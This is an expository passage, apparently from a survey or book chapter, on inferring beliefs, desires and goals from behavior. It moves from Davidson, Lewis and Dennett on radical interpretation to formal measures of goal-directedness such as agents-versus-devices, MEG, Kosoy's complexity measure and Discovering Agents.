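Suppose a man named Karl shouts "Ionlay!" whenever a lion comes near. The word may mean "lion," or it may mean "zebra" and Karl mistakes lions for zebras. We can't learn what his words mean without knowing what he believes, and vice versa. Davidson's solution is the **principle of charity**, which is to interpret Karl so that he comes out, as far as possible, "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good." We have to use our own standards of truth and goodness, since we have no others.

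Karl and his word come from *Radical Interpretation*, by the philosopher David Lewis (1974), which poses a larger problem. Lewis supposes that we know every physical fact about Karl, down to the charges of his particles, and have to derive his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. He is asking how the physical facts determine these things, not how anyone would find them out. He offers six principles, of which two matter most for preferences.

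Under the *Rationalization Principle*, Karl's beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for what his body does. If his arm goes up, raising it should be among the options with the highest expected utility for him.

Lewis's version of charity allows Karl to disagree with us. It requires that a single way of learning would lead roughly from our experience to our beliefs and from Karl's experience to his. Similarly, a single set of basic values should yield roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires when combined with his. The match is only rough because upbringing also matters; Karl may, for example, have learned to like raw eel.

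In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) argues that many philosophers have misread Lewis. According to Elliott, Lewis thought that beliefs and desires are states with causes and effects, and that common sense defines them by the roles they play. We label these states with contents much as we label temperatures with numbers. On this reading, Lewis is closer to the mentalists than Dennett is, because good predictions wouldn't be enough to show that Karl had beliefs and desires if no state in him played the right role.

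### How belief and desire trade off

Elliott also notes that Lewis often treated a person's beliefs and desires as a single system. One reason is that behavior constrains them only in combination. Suppose there is cheese down one of two paths, and an animal goes left. It may want the cheese and think the cheese is on the left, or it may want to avoid the cheese and think the cheese is on the right.

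Let u be the value of the cheese to the animal and p the probability, in its opinion, that the cheese is on the left. Going left is then worth p × u and going right is worth (1 − p) × u, so going left is worth (2p − 1) × u more.

| Attribution | u | p | Going left | Going right | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes cheese, fairly sure it is on the left | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
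| Loves cheese, slightly inclines to the left | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Dislikes cheese, fairly sure it is on the right | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 0.8 |

The advantage is the same in all three cases, so even an animal that makes Boltzmann-rational mistakes would go left equally often in each. Some philosophers build this dependence into their definitions of belief and desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker, for whom to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true.

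More observations help only if we make more assumptions. If the animal reaches the cheese and eats it, it presumably doesn't dislike cheese, unless it has mistaken the cheese for something else. Dennett illustrates the same circle with a man standing under a tree. To infer that the man thinks it is raining, we have to assume he wants to stay dry, and to infer that he wants to stay dry, we have to assume he thinks the tree will shelter him. We could ask him, but his answer is evidence only if he wants to tell the truth.

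Dennett avoids the circularity of inferring beliefs and desires from each other with the normative assumption that a creature generally believes and wants what it ought to. If an animal goes left, where cheese is in plain view, we can assume it believes the cheese is there and infer that it went left because it wanted the cheese.

### A Martian who needs no psychology

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection to the intentional stance by imagining Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. They would not need to attribute beliefs to us, just as engineers do not need to attribute them to thermostats. If having beliefs depends on whether somebody finds it useful to attribute them, then we have beliefs from our own point of view but not from the Martians'.

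Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a regularity in the world even if all their predictions were correct. They might predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move and his vocal cords vibrate as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But they could do this without seeing that countless other movements, by him or by anyone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

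Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a human and the Martian. They hear a woman on the phone tell her husband to pick up some wine on the way home, since he is bringing the boss to dinner. The human predicts that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among much else, how the car will slow down in time to avoid a collision five miles away. To someone without the idea that people pursue goals, the human's success would seem inexplicable.

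This reply shows that the pattern doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance, but it doesn't specify which other descriptions the intentional one must improve on. Describing a thermostat as wanting 20 degrees is much shorter than listing every movement of its switch, but so is an engineer's rule that it turns on below one temperature and off above another. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, interpretationists such as Dennett require that beliefs and desires explain a system's behavior better than its physics or design does. If the engineer's rule explains the thermostat at least as well, the thermostat fails this test, even for people who don't know the rule. The test is stricter than the one in *True Believers*, where the thermostat remains at the bottom of the scale.

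Observers still have some choice about which pattern to use. One may use a simple pattern that often fails, while another uses a complicated pattern that fails less often. Dennett says that both can make money by betting on their patterns. The choice depends on how serious errors would be and how much time there is to calculate.

### Two interpretations of one person

Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret their acquaintance Ella differently and predict what she will do on 100 occasions. They agree 90 times and are right in 84 of those cases. They disagree on the other ten, and each is right five times. Each is therefore right 89 times, and neither can find a rule in the failures that would improve their predictions. They may disagree about whether she will order steak or lobster, or about something as serious as whether she will take her own life.

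Davidson accepts that rival interpretations are possible but thinks they record the same facts in different ways, as Fahrenheit and Celsius do. Dennett considers this a poor comparison, because switching scales doesn't change a weather forecast, while Brown and Jones make different predictions about Ella. He holds that both have found real patterns and that no deeper fact determines which set of beliefs and desires is really hers. Someone who takes preferences to be inner states would answer that her brain determines this. Dennett thinks a pattern in behavior needn't have a matching pattern in the brain, though he considers some version of the hypothesis that they match likely.

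In *True Believers*, Dennett uses a comparison from McCarthy to explain why such ties should be rare for people. The longer a coded message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated ways of decoding it will both make sense. People do so many different things that Dennett expects radically different but equally good interpretations of their behavior to be negligible in practice. Rival interpretations of a thermostat are easy to find because it does so little.

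### Whether charity finds rationality or assumes it

An interpreter who starts by assuming that people are rational will unsurprisingly find them rational. Dennett accepted part of this objection in 1971, when he called explanation by beliefs and desires "vacuous as psychology." He predicted that if we asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. The prediction would be just as safe for Martian mathematicians, so it reveals nothing about how human minds work. He described such explanations as loans of intelligence, which a theorist has to repay by finding the mechanism behind the behavior.

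But an assumption built into a method can still fail. The method doesn't work on stones, and it could have failed on people. Lewis holds that beliefs and desires roughly fit the principles by definition, but that it is a matter of fact that almost every human being has states that fit them. A particular attribution can fail too. If Ella fires a gun that we said she believed was unloaded, we could save our account by adding that she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, but each addition makes the description longer and less useful. Dennett explains the method's success by evolution, since creatures that mostly believed falsehoods or wanted what harmed them would have left few descendants.

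It is harder to say how much irrationality the method can tolerate. Elliott stresses that Lewis required only "near-enough" rationality, and Dennett denied in 1971 that anyone could fix a permitted level of error. Weak chess players who make three illegal moves per game without noticing are playing chess badly, not playing a variant that allows three illegal moves. In the same way, people who reason badly are still subject to the ordinary standards of reasoning. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, questions whether there is one set of standards. Research on how people attribute beliefs has found that they use many norms, so interpretationists must either stop defining belief by norms or accept a list of norms that varies with the context.

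The principle of charity also doesn't determine what Nora wants when she takes cake every evening and may regret it every morning. A person ought to want both to enjoy dessert and to stay healthy, and she is right about what is on the plate either way. A strong realist would insist that she has a definite set of desires, even if no interpreter can discover it. Dennett holds that when people are so conflicted that the rules of interpretation yield no stable answer, there may be no fact about exactly what they want.

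## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Dennett judged the intentional stance by how well it predicts behavior, but he never quantified how much better it must predict than a rival description. Several computer scientists have since tried to do so by measuring **goal-directedness**, the degree to which the pursuit of some goal explains a system's behavior. Their measures differ mainly in which rival description they compare with the goal-based one.

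### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two hypotheses about a system. Either it is a *device*, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or it is an *agent*, which chooses actions that serve a goal but makes some mistakes. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of one half. Neither specifies a particular rule or goal. Each is a *mixture*, which spreads its probability over many rules or many goals and predicts with their weighted average. After watching the system, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

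P(agent | behavior) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behavior under the agent mixture, and D is its probability under the device mixture.

The test world is a grid with walls and four balloons, colored red, green, blue and magenta. A triangle moves up, down, left or right, along whatever path the experimenter wants to test. A device's next move depends only on what is in the cell in front of it (six possibilities) and its last move (four possibilities). That makes 24 situations. A deterministic rule assigns one of four moves to each, so there are 4²⁴ rules, or more than 10¹⁴. The agent mixture contains only four goals, one for each balloon. An agent knows the map and usually takes a shortest route to its balloon.

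The device mixture initially gives each of the triangle's four possible moves a probability of 1/4 in every situation. If the triangle has met a situation once and moved left, the probability of left the next time is 2/5. After nine left moves out of nine, it is 10/13. A device therefore explains repetitive behavior well but does badly when the triangle keeps meeting new situations. The agent mixture assigns a path slightly less probability because any of the balloons could be the goal, and less still each time the triangle leaves the best route. If there is only one best move at each of 20 steps and the triangle always makes it, the agent mixture gives the path a probability of at least 1/84. Guessing every move at random would give it a probability of less than one in a trillion.

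The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the probability each mixture gave to six paths. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Path | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | almost 0 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | almost 0 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | almost 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | almost 1 |
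| Heads for one balloon, then turns back for the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | almost 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

On the straight path to the magenta balloon, the agent hypothesis was more than 900 times as likely as the device hypothesis. The slow route to the blue balloon also counted as an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to reach it. For the path that changes direction, Orseau and colleagues used agents that can switch goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. Without switching, the agent mixture scored 92.1, and the path would have counted as a device's.

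The verdict on the random path deserves some caution, because guessing each move at random would have scored 138.6, better than either mixture. The triangle had a 92 percent probability of being a device only because devices predicted its path slightly less badly than agents did, and the test has no third option. The verdict on the wall-following path also depends on the four goals the agents could have, which didn't include avoiding walls, a goal an observer might attribute to the triangle. Adding that goal might not have changed the result, though, because the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" is so short.

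Orseau and colleagues informally discuss some real machines. They place the thermostat on the border between device and agent, since "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. They consider AlphaGo's policy network much more like an agent. This part of the Go-playing program can play well by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. Describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the description "it wants to win at Go" is short. So a system can count as an agent on this approach even if it doesn't plan. The approach would classify the two vacuum cleaners, one with a lookup table and one with a search, in the same way.

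Outside a small grid, the observer needs a way to weight all possible rules and goals. Orseau and colleagues consider the usual choice, which halves the weight for each extra bit of description. But some device programs consist of a goal and a planning routine, so every agent can also be described as a device by adding the bits for the routine. Observed behavior can therefore never favor the agent hypothesis over the device hypothesis by more than a fixed amount. Armstrong and Mindermann used a similar argument to turn any decomposition into a degenerate one with little added complexity.

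Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing long running times, which counts against devices that contain a planner. That creates the opposite problem. The framework doesn't penalize agents for planning, so almost everything might look like an agent. To correct for this, they propose penalizing goals more heavily, for instance by counting each bit of a goal's description twice. An observer who corrected for it differently could reach a different verdict on the same behavior. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability.

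### How well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the device hypothesis. Its measure, **maximum entropy goal-directedness** (MEG), is how much better than blind guessing we can predict a system's behavior by supposing that it pursues a certain goal. *Entropy* is a measure of randomness.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or on the right, and the mouse sees where it is and then goes one way or the other. To calculate MEG:

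1. Choose the decision to explain, here the mouse's direction, and a utility function, here 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For every expected utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. These model policies range from the worst possible performance to the best, and each assumes as little as possible apart from how well the mouse does.
3. Pick the model policy that best predicts the mouse's actual behavior.
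4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actions, and subtract the same average for blind guessing.

For a policy π and a utility function U, this gives

MEG(π, U) = max over models m of E[ Σ ( log m(action | observation) − log(1/n) ) ],

where n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

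Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, although MacDermott and colleagues label the policy 0.8, which is its success rate. For a single decision, the model policies are Boltzmann-rational, except that they multiply each utility by a number β, which represents how rational the mouse is. The best model has β = log 2, or about 0.69, because it then also goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8.

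The average log probability under this model is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Blind guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 *nats*, the unit of information used with natural logarithms. A mouse that always finds the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its average log probability is 0 and its MEG is 0.69.

We can also read the score as evidence. If the first mouse reaches the cheese on 16 of 20 runs, the model makes those runs about 47 times as likely as blind guessing does, since e^(20 × 0.193) ≈ 47. More decisions allow more evidence, so the maximum score rises with the size of the problem, and a score of 5 may be close to perfect in one environment but poor in another.

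Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because the best β halves and the model's predictions stay the same. MacDermott and colleagues deliberately designed the score this way. If they had fixed β at 1, a perfect mouse would have scored as more goal-directed with utilities of 2 and −2 than with 1 and −1, though both pairs express the same preference.

### A mouse that always avoids the cheese

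β can also be negative, in which case the model favors actions with lower utility. A mouse that runs from the cheese every time is as predictable as one that always finds it, so it also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the grounds that MEG measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, and nobody misses the cheese every time by accident. They add that anyone who dislikes the result can put a minus sign in front of the score whenever a system does worse than random.

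Even with the minus sign, MEG doesn't settle what the mouse wants, because Armstrong and Mindermann's change of signs applies here too. Nora, who always takes cake and leaves fruit, gets the maximum score for the goal of eating cake. Without the minus sign, she also gets it for the goal of eating healthily. With the minus sign, only the cake goal gets a positive score, but using the sign amounts to making the normative assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want.

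### When the goal is unknown

If nobody knows which utility function a system might be pursuing, MEG takes the highest score across a class of them. The user picks *target variables*, the features of the world the system might care about, and the class includes every utility function over those variables. For the mouse and the cheese, only three functions matter: one that favors getting the cheese, one that favors missing it, and one that is indifferent.

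If the target variables include the system's own actions, the class of utility functions contains the policy-matching utility, and every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore leave the actions out, and for the same reason they see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes. But other features of the world can also record what the system did, as the marks from the vacuum cleaner's wheels would, so the user has to choose the targets carefully.

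MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's actions affect a target only through something else, the system is at least as goal-directed toward that intermediate thing as toward the target. If the mouse's movements affect its dinner only through the square where it ends up, its score for reaching the square will be at least as high as its score for eating. This helps detect distant goals, because an agent with plans for next week must also show some goal-directedness about tomorrow. But it also means that a high score doesn't show whether a system wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else.

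### MEG in a windy grid

They tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid four squares high and ten wide. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, and a cliff runs along the top row between the two corners. At each step, the wind has a 30 percent chance of blowing the agent one square further up than its move would take it. The goal is worth 10 points, a cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

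In one experiment, the agent moved at random on some steps and made the best move on the rest. With 10 percent random moves, its MEG for the environment's reward function was 2.4, and with 50 percent it was 0.2. When a neural network was used to search for the utility function that best predicted the behavior, the scores were 26.1 and 2.9, respectively. With 90 percent random moves, both kinds of score were close to zero.

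The agent's score for the official reward was low even when it chose the best available move nine times in ten. This probably has to do with the kind of mistakes it made. The models in MEG make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, but this agent stepped toward the cliff as readily as in any other wrong direction. Orseau and colleagues' agents make indiscriminate mistakes like these. Both measures assume that agents make mistakes in a particular way, and a system that makes them differently can look less goal-directed than it is.

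Another experiment used perfect agents and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. With one, two, three and four squares, the scores for the official reward were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. The scores mostly fell as the goal grew because more policies do well on an easier task, which makes doing well weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing the goal. The scores for the best utility function the network could find stayed between 32 and 36. The perfect agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that counted only those squares predicted their behavior better than the goal they had been optimized for. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best function. With one goal square, it found one that scored 34.3 on average, less than the official reward's 37.8.

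Computing MEG requires running many policies in the environment, which may take too much computation for large problems. MEG also describes a system only in the situations the system actually encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move might get very different scores because that move takes them to different parts of the grid.

MEG is also limited because it compares goal-based explanations only with blind guessing. Suppose a spring always pulls a door shut. If we treat the door's movement as a decision between opening and closing, and its position as the target, the spring gets the maximum score. Yet explaining how a spring works tells us just as much as saying that it wants the door shut. MEG doesn't test whether a goal explains the behavior better than physics or design does. Orseau and colleagues attempt such a test by comparing descriptions of a system as an agent and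 as a device.

### Comparing a goal with the work it takes

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, proposes a measure that rules out the policy-matching utility by its length. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she defines the score of a policy π as the highest value, over all utility functions U and starting beliefs B, of

K(simplest policy that does at least as well as π) − K(U and B).

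K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. "At least as well" means with an expected utility at least as high, given U and B. As is standard, the starting beliefs give more probability to worlds with shorter programs, and B specifies the programming language in which length is measured.

Suppose a goal and the beliefs that go with it take 1,000 bits to write down, and no program shorter than 5,000 bits serves that goal as well as the system does. The system then scores at least 4,000. A system gets a high score only if it does well at a goal that is easy to state but hard to achieve.

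The policy-matching utility function takes about as many bits to describe as the policy. The policy already does as well as possible on that function, so the difference is about zero. A utility function that treats everything as equally good is very short, but a trivial program does as well on it as any other program, so the difference is again about zero.

Attributing a goal to a system also scores badly if the system keeps failing to achieve it. Suppose we claim that a chess champion wants to lose. A very short program that resigns on its first move achieves that goal far better, so the measure gives the claim no support. Kosoy uses this measure to argue, contrary to Armstrong and Mindermann, that we can infer a utility function from behavior. Kosoy looks for the goal that is simplest relative to the complexity of achieving it, rather than the simplest explanation of a policy. But the measure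 can find only goals that a system is good at achieving. If Nora wants to eat healthily and never manages it, we can't detect that wish from her score, so Kosoy's answer also relies on a normative assumption.

Any policy that a computer could follow scores at most about as high as its own complexity. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore interprets the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. A long list of random actions is complex without being good at anything, and Kosoy conjectures that adding coin flips to a program doesn't, on average, produce a high score. The theoretical agent AIXI has an infinite score. It would plan perfectly under beliefs of this kind, but no computer could run it. Measuring complexity in a different programming language changes the score by at most a fixed amount. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's earlier measure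 of intelligence has no such limit, and it also takes the system's reward as given.

Length alone is a strange measure of difficulty because it ignores running time. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would be short, although it would take far longer than the age of the universe to choose a move. If running time doesn't matter, this program may do as well as any real one, so a strong program built from millions of learned numbers might score hardly more than the few bits in a search routine. Kosoy expects to replace plain length with measures suited to agents with limited computing power. Nobody can calculate the present score anyway, since there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

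The measure also doesn't guarantee a unique utility function for a system. Kosoy doubts there is any standard way to assign a utility function to a rock, and hopes for agreement only when the score is very high. She conjectured that if AIXI's behavior was optimal for two utility functions, they would have to be nearly equivalent. A later note in the same post says this is false as stated, though other versions might be true.

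*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) takes a simpler approach. It compares how likely a policy is to result from optimizing a randomly chosen reward function with how likely it is to be picked at random.

### Missing cheese and immovable stones

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) test MEG on three awkward variations of the mouse example. The first removes the cheese. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so nobody can tell a mouse looking for it from one wandering about. The second replaces the mouse with a stone that can't move, and the third replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

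MEG gives a score of zero in all three cases. MacDermott and colleagues proved that no system is goal-directed toward something it can't affect. The stone has only one thing it can do, so blind guessing already predicts it perfectly. In the black hole case, every policy has the same expected utility, so the only model left is blind guessing. This holds as long as the utility function depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the black hole. If the target also includes the side the mouse came from, a mouse that always goes left gets the maximum score.

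Rajcic and Søgaard reply that where there is no cheese, zero is also the highest possible score, so every behavior there is equally goal-directed. That is correct, but it matters only if we take a score of zero to mean that the mouse has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues explicitly say that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't necessarily mean there is no goal. A mouse that has always hunted for cheese presumably still wants it when there is none, but we would have to put cheese back to test this.

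A related difficulty is that an agent may fail at a task because it can't do it rather than because it doesn't want to. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a possible remedy by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who measure a system's abilities separately, then assess how fully it uses them for a given task.

### Which cheese, exactly?

Their objection about the *granularity* of goals is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or would any do? Does it want cheese, or only to stop being hungry? Would it still go to the cheese if it couldn't eat it until tomorrow? Would legal ownership of the cheese be enough? In general, we need to distinguish a goal with several conditions from one with the same conditions plus another.

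More experiments can answer some of these questions. If a researcher swaps the cheese for bread and the mouse loses interest, hunger alone doesn't explain its behavior. MEG can measure the difference if the type of food is among the target variables. But if the mouse has only encountered yellow cheese, "get cheese" and "get something yellow" receive the same score, and there is always another distinction that nobody has tested. Scientists have this problem with every hypothesis that goes beyond their data. It limits how precisely we can state the mouse's goal, but it is no reason to doubt that a mouse that keeps finding the cheese is more goal-directed than one that wanders.

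Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid, each able to smell the cheese and respond to the other. If the first mouse sees the second walk away from the cheese, the second may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. The first mouse's best move depends on what it expects of the second, which depends on what the second expects of the first. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A researcher could calculate MEG for the first mouse by holding the second's policy fixed and treating it as part of the environment, but the score would then apply only to encounters with a mouse like the second.

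Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these problems that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits the framework used to model it, not a property of the system itself. They recommend observing how goal-directed behavior develops in realistic simulations with many agents, without trying to identify the goals first.

Their examples support part of this conclusion, since the score does depend on the framework. But two researchers who agree on the decision, the target variables and the environment will both get 0.19 for the mouse that finds the cheese 80 percent of the time, whatever their beliefs about mice. A simulation also requires a choice of framework, because someone has to decide what to simulate and which patterns count as goal-directed.

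### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a more general case in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from a common definition of agency with four conditions and argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice. They call the set of these choices a *reference frame*.

An agent needs a boundary between itself and its surroundings. But when someone explores a room with a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the room. Similarly, if a neural network controls a robot, the agent could be the whole network or only its last few layers, with the earlier layers counted as part of its senses.

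A goal-directed system also has to be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, unlike a wall that falls because a wrecking ball hits it. One formal test for this uses a diagram of causes and effects, and the result can change when the researcher chooses different variables for the same situation.

The third condition is a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need another principle to dismiss goals like these as meaningless.

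Finally, an agent adapts. A vacuum cleaner that cleans dirty squares and moves on from clean ones seems to adapt to the dirt, but we could also call its rule fixed, because it always responds to the same input in the same way.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a proof and a mathematical definition of reference frames to later work. The comparison with physics is only partly apt, because there is no general formula for converting a system's goal-directedness from one frame to another. Two observers on different trains disagree about how fast a bird is flying, but each can calculate the other's figure from the trains' speeds.

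Frame-dependence also doesn't make every frame equally good. Abel and colleagues sometimes call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they suggest that Dennett's approach could supply a principle for choosing, which is to prefer frames that help us predict or explain more. The measures in this section apply versions of that principle to goals. When we compare agent and device explanations of the broken thermostat, "it always outputs 20" predicts its behavior as well as any goal does. On Kosoy's measure, a goal for this thermostat would score close to zero because the program that achieves it is so short. MEG can mislead us more easily, since it would give the thermostat the maximum score if we chose the temperature setting as the target.

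The measures deal with the policy-matching utility in different ways, and each leaves something for the user to decide:

| Measure | What the goal has to beat | What excludes the policy-matching utility | What the user still chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Input-output rules | It isn't on the list of goals, or it is too long | The goals, the rules and their starting probabilities |
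| MEG | Blind guessing | The targets leave out the system's actions | The decisions, the targets and the environment |
| Kosoy | The length of the goal itself | It is as long as the policy | The system's inputs and outputs, and a language for measuring length |

Some of these choices matter less as evidence accumulates. If two observers start with different but not extreme probabilities for agents and devices, a long enough record will usually lead them to similar conclusions, provided they consider the same rules and goals. A longer record won't help if the right goal is missing from the list, or if nobody measured the variable that the goal involves. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that looking inside the system might help. If researchers could work out the procedure a neural network had learned, they might be able to tell which variables its goal involved and whether it would still pursue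 that goal in new situations.

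## Criteria that look inside the program

A measure based only on behavior gives two systems the same score if they have the same policy. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine to show that you can't tell from behavior whether something is intelligent, and the machine raises the same problem for preferences.

Block's machine can hold a typed conversation for an hour because its programmers have written out every sensible conversation of that length. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with the exchange so far and replies with the next line. The machine could pass for a person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster and that any intelligence in the conversation belonged to the programmers.

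Suppose the programmers modeled the machine's lines on a woman who loves sailing. The machine will bring up boats, say it would rather be at sea, and argue with a judge who calls sailing dull. If a preference is a pattern in choices, the machine prefers sailing to office work, at least as far as anyone can show a preference by typing. A mentalist who looks inside the machine for the state behind these replies will find only a list of conversations.

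One reply is that no such table could fit in the universe. Even if a judge had only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, 27 turns would allow 10⁸¹ different conversations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real machine that talks this well must therefore work out its replies, so good conversation is strong evidence of internal processing. Block answered that an account of what intelligence is should also be right about machines nobody could build. Some lookup tables do exist, too. The vacuum cleaner's has four lines, and chess tables covering every position with seven or fewer pieces let a program play those endings perfectly without searching ahead.

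### A variable that tracks what is wanted

In *An algorithm with preferences*, Stuart Armstrong looks for a variable inside the program that tracks the program's preferences. In the vacuum cleaner that searches, an obvious candidate is the number of clean squares, which it uses to choose between plans. Changing one instruction so that the program counted dirty squares instead would stop it cleaning either square. Getting the same result from the cleaner with the lookup table would mean rewriting its lines one by one, and Block's machine would have more lines to rewrite than there are atoms in the universe.

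The program has to use the variable to choose what to do, as well as to track something. A fuel gauge tracks the gasoline in a tank, but it has no preference about how much is there. Even when a program does use the variable to choose, somebody has to decide what the variable stands for. Suppose the cleaner's sensor registers a square as clean whenever there is a rug on it. The code is the same whether the total stands for clean squares or for squares the sensor registers as clean.

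Armstrong took up this problem in a later post about black-box and white-box access. Someone with black-box access sees only a system's inputs and outputs, while someone with white-box access can also read its code. He argues that the code still needs interpreting, because nothing in it marks which parts are beliefs, wants or mistakes. Programmers can name a variable "clean squares," but the name doesn't affect what the program does, and a trained neural network has no such names.

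### Acting differently when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximize its profit fits this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size may block a pipe as well as any plug could, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

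Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

The experimenter then changes the setup and gives the mouse enough trials to learn what changed. If the cheese is now on the right only one time in ten, a mouse that wants cheese should switch to going left. It should also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips to the other side three times out of four, because choosing left is then the best way to end up on the right.

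The same kind of experiment can separate ends from means, which MEG can't do. Suppose the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies a system's decisions and what they aim at under certain assumptions, including that agents choose optimally and never change their behavior without a reason.

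A thermostat fails the test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would have produced a different network, but the finished network has fixed weights and can't adapt. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, which is close to what Block said about his programmers.

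This conclusion depends on how we separate a policy from the learning that changes it. A complete policy covers every history, including those in which the mouse discovers that the cheese has moved, so in that sense even the mouse never changes its policy. A network with a memory can also respond to signs that its actions have new effects, although its weights stay the same. Block's machine stores replies for a judge who tells it that a storm is coming, so it will change its sailing plans just as the woman would. The test needs a further condition on how the machine produces its replies to exclude it.

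### States that change as beliefs should

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, set conditions on a machine's internal states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent tries to collect rewards but gets only indirect evidence about the state of the world. Biehl and Virgo assume that we know how the machine works physically. We may interpret it as solving a POMDP if we can read each of its internal states as a belief, meaning a set of probabilities, so that two things hold. Whenever an input arrives, the machine must move to a state that stands for the belief Bayes' rule would give, and its outputs must be the best ones for the goal, given its current belief.

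For example, suppose that cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and that a robot's smell sensor points to the correct side 80 percent of the time. The robot has a counter that starts at 0, goes up by one when the sensor points right, and goes down by one when it points left. Each reading to the right should multiply the odds that the cheese is there by 0.8/0.2 = 4. We can therefore read a count of 0 as a 50 percent probability that the cheese is on the right, 1 as 80 percent, and 2 as 94 percent. But if the counter can't go above 2, this interpretation fails, because a third reading to the right leaves the count at 2 when the probability should rise to 98 percent.

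Most real machines and animals would fail in the same way, because they only approximate Bayes' rule. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that their definition does not cover approximate reasoning. It requires beliefs to be consistent but not true, so a machine can count as an agent even if nearly all its beliefs are false. Unlike Kenton and colleagues, they do not consider how the machine came to exist.

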